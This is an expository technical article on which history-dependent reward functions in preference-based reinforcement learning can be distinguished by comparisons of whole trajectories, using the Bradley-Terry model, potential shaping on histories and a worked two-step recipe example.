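# Which history-dependent reward functions trajectory comparisons cannot tell apart

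## Rewards that depend on history, and how comparisons are modelled

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts step by step, such as a robot controller or a chatbot) when nobody can write down a precise measure of success. People watch two recordings of the agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm then fits a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, so that the preferred recordings tend to have higher totals, and the agent learns to act in ways that raise the total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The method has since become a standard stage in training large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

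Usually, more than one reward function fits the choices equally well. Two reward functions can assign different rewards to individual steps and still give every recording the same total, and then no further comparisons of recordings can distinguish them. The problem grows when the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it, because such a function has far more values to set. Working out which reward functions the choices leave open, and whether it matters which one the agent trains on, requires some vocabulary from the theory of sequential decisions.

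### States, actions and returns

Most of that theory starts from the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation such as a robot's position and what it is holding. It takes an action and moves to a next state, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action. A run from start to finish is an episode. The history at a given step is everything the agent has observed and done since the episode began, including the action at that step. The history of a complete episode is a trajectory, and a shorter stretch of behaviour is a segment.

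Each step earns a reward, and the sum of a trajectory's rewards is its return:

G(τ) = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The letter τ (tau) stands for the trajectory, and r₁, r₂ and so on stand for the rewards at each step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step adds 8.1 to the return; with γ = 1 there is no discounting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) summed rewards without discounting over short video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They noted that this amounts to modelling a person who does not mind when things happen within the clip.

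A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve randomness. The optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events in the environment and in the policy.

### When the current state is not enough

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. This is enough to reward a robot for reaching a location, but not to reward it for delivering coffee only when someone has asked for it. The request may have come several steps earlier, and the state at delivery is the same with or without it. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used this example in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) to introduce decision processes with non-Markovian rewards.

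In such a process, state transitions are still Markov and only the reward differs. A history-dependent reward is a function r that assigns a number r(h) to every history h. The return is r(h₁) + γ r(h₂) + γ² r(h₃) + ⋯, where hₜ is the history at step t. A Markov reward is the special case in which r assigns the same number to any two histories that end with the same state and action (and the same next state, if the reward uses it).

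When rewards depend on history, good behaviour may have to depend on it too, so Bacchus and colleagues let a policy map histories, instead of states, to actions. Because there are infinitely many histories, nobody can list a reward for each one, so they specified rewards in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened so far. The exact formula matters a good deal. A formula that gives a reward whenever coffee is present and was requested earlier will, after a single request, keep giving rewards at every later step where there is still coffee. To give one reward per request, the formula must add that no earlier coffee has arrived since the request.

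A history-dependent reward becomes Markov when the state includes enough memory. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for the first time an agent reaches a goal. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has already reached the goal makes this reward Markov on a slightly larger set of states. If the state is the whole history, every history-dependent reward is Markov. So whether a reward counts as non-Markovian depends on what the designer put into the state. But a long memory can require many states. An agent with two actions per step has more than a million possible action sequences after twenty steps.

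### From planning to preference learning

This early work was in planning, where someone could write the desired behaviour as a formula. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) extended the problem to agents that learn by trial and error. The idea had already come up in preference learning. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward that depended on the current observation and action or, in the Atari games, on the last four observations. They noted in a footnote that when the agent sees only part of its environment, the reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations.

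Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, developed a method for learning history-dependent rewards. They argue that someone who watches a video from start to finish judges the later part in light of the earlier part, either because something relevant has changed that the recorded state omits or because the person's own mood or memory has changed. They therefore wrote the reward as R(s, a, h), where h is a hidden memory updated at every step. In one of their tasks, a treasure gives no reward until the agent has picked up a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. In another, the agent loses a point for each step spent at the treasure during the first fifty steps and earns one afterwards, but the state contains no clock. A neural network with memory recovered rewards of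 this kind accurately. Because the labels were returns computed by a program, the experiments show that such rewards can be learned from whole-trajectory labels, but not how much real raters' judgements depend on the past.

Two newer papers learn history-dependent rewards from comparisons. In *RLAF* (2025), a finite automaton, which tracks which events have occurred and in what order, ranks pieces of behaviour in place of a human, and the agent learns its reward from those rankings. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward on beliefs, which are probability estimates of a state the agent cannot see. An agent computes its belief from everything it has observed and done, so this reward depends on history, but only through the belief.

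Conversation naturally shows the same dependence. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* that the reply "yes" makes sense only in light of what came before it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual simplification in language-model training, in which the prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action and the reward model gives the response one score. If each word counts as a step instead, that score is a history-dependent reward that is zero until the last word.

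### A two-step example

The smallest case that shows all this has two steps and no discounting. At each step the agent chooses A or B, and nothing else happens, so a history is the list of actions so far. For example, a recipe might give two quantities, each in grams (A) or ounces (B), to a reader who mildly prefers grams for the first and cares more that the second uses the same unit. The true reward at the first step is 1 for A and 0 for B. At the second step it is 2 if the action repeats the first and 0 otherwise.

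These rewards fit on a history tree, whose nodes are histories, whose branches are single steps and whose leaves are complete trajectories:

```
start
├── A  (reward 1)
│   ├── A  (reward 2)   trajectory AA   return 3
│   └── B  (reward 0)   trajectory AB   return 1
└── B  (reward 0)
    ├── A  (reward 0)   trajectory BA   return 0
    └── B  (reward 2)   trajectory BB   return 2
```

The optimal policy takes A twice, for a return of 3. If the agent instead starts with B, its best continuation is B.

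No Markov reward produces these four returns, even one that differs from step to step. Without a record of the first action, the reward at step two can depend only on the second action. Call the rewards at step one r₁(A) and r₁(B), and those at step two r₂(A) and r₂(B). Then

AA + BB = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = AB + BA,

since both sides add up the same four numbers. In the example AA + BB = 3 + 2 = 5, while AB + BA = 1 + 0 = 1. Adding a constant to all four returns does not help, because it raises both sums equally and the gap of 4 stays where it was.

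### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ to trajectory τ′ as

P(τ ≻ τ′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (G(τ) − G(τ′)))).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring τ equal β (G(τ) − G(τ′)), so the probability depends on the two trajectories only through the difference in their returns. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply choices follow returns. With β near zero, the person picks each trajectory about half the time, and as β grows, the person picks the one with the higher return almost every time. Many papers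 call this the Boltzmann model and call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

For the running example with β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Difference in return | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| AA against BA | 3 | 95% |
| AA against AB | 2 | 88% |
| BB against BA | 2 | 88% |
| AA against BB | 1 | 73% |
| BB against AB | 1 | 73% |
| AB against BA | 1 | 73% |

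With β = 2, a difference of 1 already gives 88%.

Fitting means searching for the reward function that makes people's observed choices most probable. The result depends on what form the reward is allowed to take. Suppose someone fits a Markov reward to the example, using unlimited comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs. The best fit puts A about 0.71 ahead of B at the first step and makes A and B equal at the second. It therefore predicts that people choose AA over AB half the time, but they choose it 88% of the time. An agent trained on this reward takes A and then has no reason to prefer either action. If it picks at random, its average true reward is 2, which is 1 less than the optimal policy's.

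Real raters fit the model only roughly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, accept that people are not Boltzmann-rational. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those they derive under it.

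The segments compared in the 2017 experiments were clips of one or two seconds that usually began in different states. Under a Markov reward, a clip's return does not depend on what preceded it, but under a history-dependent reward it may. In the example, a clip that shows only the action A at step two has a return of 2 or 0, depending on a step the viewer never saw. Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this problem.

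### What the choices leave open

Suppose people compare every pair of trajectories so often that the choice probabilities are known exactly. A reward function is identified if no other reward function produces the same probabilities. All the reward functions that produce the same probabilities form an equivalence class.

In the example, the true reward function is not the only one that produces the probabilities in the table. Another gives all the reward at the second step, so that A and B earn nothing at the first step and AA, AB, BA and BB earn 3, 1, 0 and 2 at the second. Every trajectory keeps its return and every probability stays the same, so the two reward functions are in the same equivalence class. The tree has six branches that need a reward but only four leaves to constrain them, so different reward functions can always give the same returns. This problem also arises in practice,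 and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that comparisons of clips do not uniquely identify the per-step reward.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) separates the question of which reward functions fit the data equally well from the question of which differences matter for a given use. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate, so R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if f(R₁) = f(R₂). It treats the use as a second function g, which might, for instance, return a reward function's optimal policies. The data suffice for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). The paper works out the consequences for Markov rewards,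 but both definitions apply unchanged to rewards on histories.

The two reward functions in the example show why the second question needs its own answer. A designer who wants an optimal policy can use either, because both make AA the best trajectory. But the functions assign different rewards to the first A, 1 and 0, and someone who wants to know whether that A was good in itself cannot learn which is right by comparing complete trajectories. Lang and colleagues restate a general result from Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities determine all returns up to one shared constant, and therefore determine the optimal policy. The result rests on strong assumptions that people see the whole trajectory, choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes with a known β, and supply probabilities for every pair of possible trajectories.

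## From comparison probabilities to trajectory returns

We can prove in a few lines of algebra that choice probabilities determine all returns up to one shared constant, and the proof shows what each assumption contributes.

### Inverting the formula

Write P for the probability of choosing τ over τ′, and Δ for G(τ) − G(τ′). The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) and 1 − P = exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

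Dividing P by 1 − P cancels the denominators and leaves the odds:

P / (1 − P) = exp(βΔ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the difference in return:

G(τ) − G(τ′) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Anyone who knows β can therefore convert a choice probability into a return difference and back. In the two-step example, with β = 1, three comparisons are enough:

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Log-odds (difference in return) |
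|---|---|---|---|
| AA over BB | 73.1% | 2.72 | 1 |
| AA over AB | 88.1% | 7.39 | 2 |
| AA over BA | 95.3% | 20.09 | 3 |

Setting the return of AA to 0 puts BB at −1, AB at −2 and BA at −3. The true returns are 3, 2, 1 and 0, each 3 higher. Skalse and colleagues prove the general case the same way, by comparing every trajectory with one arbitrary reference trajectory whose own return stays unknown. Statisticians choose a value for the unknown number by convention. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention two common choices, setting one item's score to 0 or making all the scores sum to 0. The second would make the four returns 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

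The inversion needs probabilities, and a single answer does not provide one. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Similarly, a rater who answers each question in the table once will choose AA all three times with probability 61%, and the three answers will look the same even though the underlying differences are 1, 2 and 3. When raters see each pair only once, the reward model has to infer the strengths by carrying information from one pair to another. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that standard methods rely entirely on this.

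Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood recovers the same differences as the algebra. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains the reason in a proof. For a given pair, a candidate reward's expected loss exceeds the true reward's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers the two rewards predict. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only if both rewards predict the same probability, and hence the same return difference. With unlimited data, training can therefore end at any reward function that has the right differences on the pairs people compared.

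### Chains of comparisons

Nobody has to compare every pair, because return differences add up:

[G(AA) − G(BB)] + [G(BB) − G(AB)] + [G(AB) − G(BA)] = G(AA) − G(BA).

In the example each bracket equals 1, so three comparisons at 73.1% imply that people would choose AA over BA 95.3% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two directly. Sports leagues use the same reasoning to rank teams that have played common opponents but not each other.

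The comparison graph shows when such chains exist. It has a dot for each trajectory and a line between any two that people have compared, and it is connected if a path of lines joins every pair of dots. If two return functions G and G′ give the same probability on every line, their difference, D = G′ − G, has the same value at both ends of each line. D therefore stays the same along any path, so it is constant on a connected graph. If the graph is in separate pieces, as when people only compare replies to the same prompt, D can take a different value on each piece. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) accordingly requires one normalising condition per piece.

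Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, explain the leftover constant with an electrical circuit in which scores are voltages and each compared pair is a wire. Raising every voltage by the same amount leaves the currents unchanged. In their bound, the error in an estimated difference grows with the electrical resistance between the two items. A long chain of comparisons acts like resistors in series, so it gives a less certain estimate than a direct comparison. Several separate chains between the same two items act like parallel wires and make the estimate more certain.

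With finite data, the best fit exists with finite scores only if a path of wins leads from every item to every other, a condition that Ford proved in 1957 and Han and colleagues cite. This requires more than a connected graph. Suppose raters compare BA only with AA, twenty times. AA wins all twenty with probability 38%, and then lowering BA's return always improves the fit, so no finite return is best. More comparisons solve this problem. For a fixed number of items, the estimates converge to the true differences if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line grows without bound.

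### The overall constant

Adding one constant c to every trajectory's return cannot change the optimal policy. Let p(τ | π) be the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, so that the expected return of π is

J(π) = Σ p(τ | π) G(τ), summed over all trajectories.

With the constant added, it becomes

J′(π) = Σ p(τ | π) (G(τ) + c) = J(π) + c Σ p(τ | π) = J(π) + c,

because the probabilities sum to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the gaps between them. In the example, an agent that picks at random averages 1.5 and the optimal policy gets 3. Adding 100 to every trajectory turns these into 101.5 and 103.

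The sum runs over complete trajectories, so the proof holds for policies that use the whole history and for stochastic environments with any transition probabilities. It also works from the middle of an episode. Given any history so far, every possible continuation gains the same c, so the best next action stays the best.

The proof requires that every trajectory receive the same c, which a bonus of 1 per step does not satisfy when episodes differ in length. A constant shift can also change which option is optimal if some options were left out of the comparisons. Suppose the agent may also refuse to write the recipe, and a designer assigns refusal a return of 0. Subtracting 100 from the returns of the four original trajectories then makes refusal optimal. Refusal is also a trajectory, so once people have compared it with any of the other four, its return is fixed relative to theirs and the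 constant applies to all five.

### Every score is a sum of rewards

When rewards can depend on history, no trajectory comparison can show whether people judge behaviour by adding up rewards step by step, even if we know the returns.

Take any function F that assigns a number to each complete trajectory. Set r(h) = 0 for every history that is not yet complete and, for a complete trajectory τ of T steps, set

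r(τ) = F(τ) / γ^(T−1).

Discounting multiplies the last reward by γ^(T−1), so the return is exactly F(τ). With γ = 0.9, the trajectory AA has a second-step reward of 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 and a return of 3. The construction works for any F, provided the discount factor is positive and episodes end. For example, a history-dependent reward can represent the preferences of a person who likes a recipe only when it contains an odd number of A's.

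Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, start directly from scores of this kind, which need not be sums over steps. The probability of preferring one trajectory to another depends on the difference between their scores. To keep learning feasible, they assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features of the whole trajectory, so the learner only has to find the weights. Their scores are also history-dependent returns, since the construction above can give each trajectory's score as a reward at the last step.

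So we can test the assumption that people sum rewards only if we also restrict what the rewards may depend on. If we require a Markov reward, for example, the returns of AA and BB must add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, so people would have to pick AA over AB exactly as often as they pick BA over BB. In the example, they pick AA over AB 88% of the time and BA over BB 12% of the time, so their choices don't fit a Markov reward.

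### What the data can still contradict

The Bradley-Terry model itself makes claims that comparisons can refute. For any three trajectories, the log-odds must add up:

log-odds(AA over BB) + log-odds(BB over AB) = log-odds(AA over AB).

In the example, the log-odds add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so if two of the probabilities are 73.1%, the third must be 88.1%. If people picked AA over AB only 80% of the time, the third log-odds would be 1.39, and no assignment of returns would fit all three probabilities, whether or not the reward depends on history.

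Cyclic preferences are a more drastic failure of the model. Suppose people choose AA over BB, BB over AB and AB over AA, each 73.1% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 1, so the log-odds sum to 3 around the cycle, but differences of returns must sum to 0. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a case where no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. They also note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which could all vary freely without the model, but the model has only n − 1 free scores. With four trajectories, three free scores must account for six probabilities, which leaves three independent checks on the model.

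Comparison probabilities can test whether returns describe the raters only if the comparison graph contains a loop. If raters compare only AA with each of the other three trajectories, the graph is connected but has no loop, so some set of returns fits any three probabilities perfectly. Comparing BB with AB as well closes a loop and provides a check. A project that uses all its comparisons to connect as many trajectories as possible will therefore recover returns without testing whether returns describe its raters.

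Even data that pass every check admit other explanations. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds for a pair of items i and j are

β_ij (v_i − v_j) + η_ij,

where v is the reward, β_ij measures the attention the person pays to this particular comparison and η_ij is a default leaning towards one of the two. Whatever rewards someone proposes, a suitable choice of defaults reproduces the data. Reverse the order in the example, giving AA a reward of 0, BB 1, AB 2 and BA 3, and keep every β_ij at 1. Default leanings towards AA of 2, 4 and 6 then yield the original log-odds of 1, 2 and 3. More comparisons of the same type cannot help. One needs some restriction that separates what people value from what they choose by habit or inattention, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies the most severe one by setting every default to zero and every β_ij to the same number.

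### When preferences come from a Markov reward

The opposite approach is to start from people's preferences and ask when a Markov reward is adequate. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh, 2022) does this for preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over trajectories. It starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If a person can compare any two lotteries, does so transitively, responds smoothly to changes in probability and ignores whatever two lotteries have in common, they act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

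Applied to trajectories, these axioms imply only that each trajectory has a number, which can take any value. The best policy may therefore depend on the entire past. This matches the history-dependent case, where any function on trajectories can be the return.

Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh next add an axiom they call memorylessness. When comparing two futures from the same state, a person must be able to ignore how the agent got there. The recipe example violates it: after A people prefer A next, and after B they prefer B next. Preferences that satisfy memorylessness have a utility of the form

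u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ),

where t is a single step, r(t) is its reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that comes later. Ordinary discounting is the case in which every multiplier equals γ. But multipliers can also differ from step to step, as when a player doubles the stakes. Suppose the returns were AA = 3, AB = 1, BA = 1 and BB = 0. A is then the better second action whatever came first, so memorylessness holds. It is worth 2 more than B after a first A, though, and only 1 more after a first B. Making A's reward 1 and B's reward 0 at both steps, with a multiplier of 2 for a first A and 1 for a first B, reproduces all four numbers. No sum of Markov rewards does, since AA + BB = 3 and AB + BA = 2.

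Excluding such multipliers takes a stronger axiom, additivity. It requires that replacing one past by another that ends in the same state never changes a preference, even when the past occurs in only one branch of a gamble. The stakes example breaks it. Toss a fair coin and consider two gambles:

- Heads gives AA, and tails gives an even chance of AA or BB. The expected utility is (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.25.
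- Heads gives AB, and tails gives AA. The expected utility is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.

The person prefers the gamble worth 2.25. If the first action on heads changes from A to B in both gambles, that gamble becomes worth (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 and the other becomes worth (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, so the preference flips.

The proof that additivity forces every multiplier to 1 is short. Let τ be a continuation with utility x ≠ 0, and let the empty trajectory, which stops at once, have utility 0. An even chance of τ on heads and stopping on tails is as good as an even chance of stopping on heads and τ on tails. Under additivity, putting the step t in front of the heads outcome on both sides preserves the tie, so

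½(r(t) + m(t)x) + ½ · 0 = ½ r(t) + ½ x,

which gives m(t) = 1. The utility is then a plain sum of Markov rewards, and the rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor.

This uniqueness is stronger than anything comparisons of complete trajectories can provide, because the axioms cover trajectories of every length, including the empty one. Comparing a trajectory that stops after one step with one that stops immediately isolates the reward for that step, but raters who see only whole episodes never make this comparison.

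### Matching data to its use

Skalse and colleagues order data sources and uses by ambiguity. Each sorts reward functions into classes that give the same output. A data source is "no more ambiguous than" a use if each of its classes lies inside a single class of the use, in which case the data suffice for that use.

When complete trajectories are compared on a connected graph and β is known, two history-dependent rewards give the same comparison probabilities exactly when their returns differ by a shared constant. By the proof above, such rewards have the same optimal policies, so the comparison probabilities are enough to find an optimal policy. They also distinguish some rewards that have the same optimal policies. For example, returns of 10 for AA and 0 for everything else also make AA optimal, but they imply that people choose between BB and AB at random, when people actually choose BB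 73% of the time.

Other uses need more, and some need more than the comparisons contain:

| Use | Do comparisons of complete trajectories suffice? |
|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy | Yes |
| Choose the best next action after a given history | Yes |
| Say how much better one policy is than another | Yes |
| State the expected return of a policy as an absolute number | No, because of the shared constant |
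| State the reward for one particular step | No, because many rewards share the same returns |

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity. If two rewards give identical choice probabilities, any calculation from those probabilities gives the same result for both, so further analysis of the probabilities cannot turn a "no" in this table into a "yes". The ordering assumes that people choose as the model describes, which the paper lists among its limitations.

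*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same procedure for comparisons with four possible answers. It first describes the rewards that predict the same answers, then works out which guarantees still hold.

Only different data can shrink the classes. Two sources are incomparable if each detects some change in the reward that the other misses, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. In the history tree, suppose raters also compare one-step clips, A against B, and judge only what they see. The log-odds for these clips give r(A) − r(B) = 1, although they contain no information about the second step. The reward function that assigns zero reward at the first step and all of it at the second fits every comparison of complete trajectories, but it predicts an even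 split on the clips, where people choose A 73% of the time.

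## Moving reward between steps without changing any return

Suppose a designer gives the agent 10 extra points for starting with B and takes 10 points away at the next step, whatever the agent does there. No trajectory's return changes, so comparing complete trajectories cannot reveal the change. The reward function that gives nothing at the first step of the recipe example and everything at the second works the same way. It gives 1 point less after A and 1 point more a step later. In episodes that end, every undetectable change has this form, apart from one overall constant, with any reward added or removed early on offset before the episode is over.

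### A running balance

Let r and r′ be two history-dependent reward functions, and let D(h) = r′(h) − r(h) be the change in reward at history h. Without discounting, the running sum of D along a trajectory is how much more reward r′ has given so far than r. If this sum is zero at the end, both functions give the trajectory the same return.

With discounting, the balance earns interest. If γ = 0.9, one point at the first step adds as much to the return as 1.11 points at the second, so it takes 1.11 points at the second step to cancel an overpayment of 1 at the first. A designer who waits until the tenth step has to take back 2.58. Measured in points of the next step, the balance after step t is

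Φ(hₜ) = γ^(−t) [D(h₁) + γ D(h₂) + … + γ^(t−1) D(hₜ)].

This is how far r′ would have to fall below r at the next step to make the returns accumulated under the two functions equal. At the starting history h₀, neither function has given any reward, so Φ(h₀) = 0.

Each further step adds D(hₜ₊₁) to the balance and then divides by γ to convert it into points of the following step, so Φ(hₜ₊₁) = (Φ(hₜ) + D(hₜ₊₁)) / γ. Rearranging gives

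D(hₜ₊₁) = γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

A function Φ that assigns a number to each history in this way is called a potential. The change in reward at any step is the discounted potential after the step minus the potential before it.

### The theorem and its proof

For episodes that end and any discount factor above 0, two history-dependent reward functions r and r′ give every trajectory the same return exactly when

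r′(hₜ₊₁) = r(hₜ₊₁) + γ Φ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ) at every step,

for some potential Φ that is zero at the start and at every complete trajectory.

To prove one direction, suppose such a Φ exists and add up the discounted changes along a trajectory of three steps:

[γΦ(h₁) − Φ(h₀)] + γ[γΦ(h₂) − Φ(h₁)] + γ²[γΦ(h₃) − Φ(h₂)] = γ³Φ(h₃) − Φ(h₀).

The terms in Φ(h₁) and Φ(h₂) cancel. For a trajectory of T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γ^T Φ(h_T) − Φ(h₀). Both potentials are zero, so the return stays the same.

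Conversely, suppose r and r′ give every trajectory the same return. Then the running balance can serve as the potential. It starts at zero and, by the rearranged formula above, produces the change D at every step. At the end of a trajectory it equals γ^(−T) times the difference between the two returns, which is zero because the returns are equal.

The second half of the proof works because only one path leads from the start to the history hₜ. A single sequence of reward changes therefore determines the balance, so Φ(hₜ) has one value. If the balance were defined on states instead, it might not have one value, because two paths could reach the same state with different balances.

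Even with β known, comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every return. Setting Φ(h₀) = −c and keeping Φ at zero on complete trajectories makes the sum above equal c for every trajectory, which adds c to every return. Conversely, if all returns differ by the same c, starting the balance at −c instead of 0 makes it end at zero. Two history-dependent reward functions therefore produce the same comparison probabilities exactly when they differ by a potential that is zero on every complete trajectory and can take any value at h₀.

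### The example with its rewards moved

In the recipe example, with no discounting, let Φ(A) = −3 and Φ(B) = 4. The new function gives 3 points less than the original for A at the first step and 4 points more for B. At the second step, it adds 3 points if the first step was A and subtracts 4 if it was B, so the return is unchanged.

| History | True reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
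| A | 1 | Φ(A) − 0 = −3 | −2 |
| B | 0 | Φ(B) − 0 = +4 | 4 |
| AA | 2 | 0 − Φ(A) = +3 | 5 |
| AB | 0 | 0 − Φ(A) = +3 | 3 |
| BA | 0 | 0 − Φ(B) = −4 | −4 |
| BB | 2 | 0 − Φ(B) = −4 | −2 |

The returns are still −2 + 5 = 3 for AA, −2 + 3 = 1 for AB, 4 − 4 = 0 for BA and 4 − 2 = 2 for BB, so the choice probabilities do not change. But under the true reward the first A earns 1 point more than the first B, and under the new one it earns 6 points less.

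The same potential also leaves returns unchanged when γ = 0.9. The reward for the first A is then 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7, and the second-step rewards are those in the table. The return of AA is −1.7 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.8, which equals its return under the true rewards, 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

Some differences between single rewards stay the same. After a first A, for example, the new function gives 5 for another A and 3 for B, a gap of 2, which is also the true gap. When two final steps follow the same history, any potential adds the same amount to both, so comparisons identify the difference between their rewards. Differences between earlier steps can change, because the potentials after those steps can differ.

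A designer can also add 100 to every return by raising the reward for both first actions by 100, raising every second-step reward by 100, or splitting the 100 between the steps. None of these choices changes how any two trajectories compare.

### Counting what comparisons leave free

Each branch of the history tree has one reward, and each incomplete history, including the start, has one potential. The potentials can take any values, and different choices always give different reward functions. So the number of independent ways to change the reward without changing any comparison equals the number of incomplete histories.

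The example has six branches and three incomplete histories (the start, A and B). Comparisons can therefore identify 6 − 3 = 3 quantities, the three independent differences among the four returns.

A tree with two options at each of ten steps has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 rewards. It has 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023 incomplete histories, and so 1,023 free directions. The other 1,023 dimensions are the independent differences among the 1,024 returns. Knowing every comparison probability exactly therefore determines half of the 2,046 dimensions of the reward.

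If every incomplete history has b branches, there are b rewards for each free potential, so 1/b of the directions are free. That is half with two options, and one in 50,000 for a language model that chooses among 50,000 possible next tokens. Even then, the free directions are enough to rearrange the reward along any single trajectory in any way.

### Any split along one trajectory

For any trajectory of T steps and any T numbers whose discounted sum equals its return, some reward function in the equivalence class assigns those numbers to its steps. To construct it, let D be the difference between the chosen numbers and the original rewards along this trajectory, and let Φ equal the running balance at each history on the path. The balance ends at zero because the chosen numbers have the same discounted sum as the original rewards. If Φ is zero at every other incomplete history, then by the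 theorem all other returns stay the same.

If the return of a ten-step trajectory is fixed, nine of its step rewards can be chosen freely, and they determine the tenth. Comparisons of complete trajectories do not favour any choice of these rewards over another. Without some further assumption, a spike in the learned reward at the seventh step is therefore no evidence that raters cared about that step.

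Trajectories that begin the same way cannot choose their splits independently. In the example, every reward function that gives the right returns has the following form, where x and y can be any numbers:

| First step | Second step is A | Second step is B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns x | AA earns 3 − x | AB earns 1 − x |
| B earns y | BA earns −y | BB earns 2 − y |

The true reward has x = 1 and y = 0, and the function with moved rewards has x = −2 and y = 4. Putting all of AA's return on the first step requires x = 3, but then AB also earns 3 at its first step and must lose 2 at its second. Splitting AB's return evenly requires x = 0.5, so a designer can't do both. For trajectories that begin with B, the split depends only on y, so the designer can choose it independently of x.

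In general, two trajectories share the rewards on every step before they diverge. Those with a long common opening therefore share many rewards, while those that differ from the first action share only the overall constant.

### Recordings that stop early

Each free potential could be measured by a comparison that raters of complete trajectories never make. Under r′, the return of an unfinished history hₜ changes from G(hₜ) to G(hₜ) + γ^t Φ(hₜ) − Φ(h₀), because the sum stops before later rewards cancel the term γ^t Φ(hₜ). Someone who compares an episode that stops at hₜ with a complete one therefore measures the potential at hₜ. Skalse and colleagues prove the same formula for Markov rewards.

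In the example with β = 1, a recording that stops after A is worth 1 under the true reward, and raters who judge only what they have seen choose AA over it 88% of the time. Under the function with moved rewards, the same recording is worth −2, and they choose AA over it 99% of the time. For B, the preference reverses. Raters choose BB over a recording that stops after B 88% of the time under the true reward and 12% under the function with moved rewards.

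Two such comparisons determine Φ(A) and Φ(B), and a third, between any trajectory and an empty recording worth 0, determines the overall constant. The three free directions therefore require three extra comparisons, while the ten-step tree requires 1,023, one for each incomplete history. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.8 covers the extreme case, in which people compare trajectory segments of any length, including empty ones. Those comparisons leave no freedom to choose a potential, and only the rewards for impossible transitions remain undetermined.

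The extra data remove the ambiguity only for raters who treat a recording that stops early as a finished episode. Other raters may imagine the rest. If they always imagine the best ending, a recording that stops after A is worth 3 to them, the same as AA, and they choose between the two at random. Their answers then fit a reward with x = 3, whatever the first A alone is worth to them.

### The same theorem for Markov rewards

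Skalse and colleagues worked out the Markov case first. Their Theorem 3.7 shows that the exact returns of all possible trajectories from an initial state determine the reward up to potential shaping, with a potential that is zero at every initial state, and arbitrary changes on transitions that no episode can reach. Their Theorem 3.9 shows that Bradley-Terry comparisons of the same trajectories leave the same ambiguity, except that the potential may take any shared value k at the initial states, which lowers every return by k.

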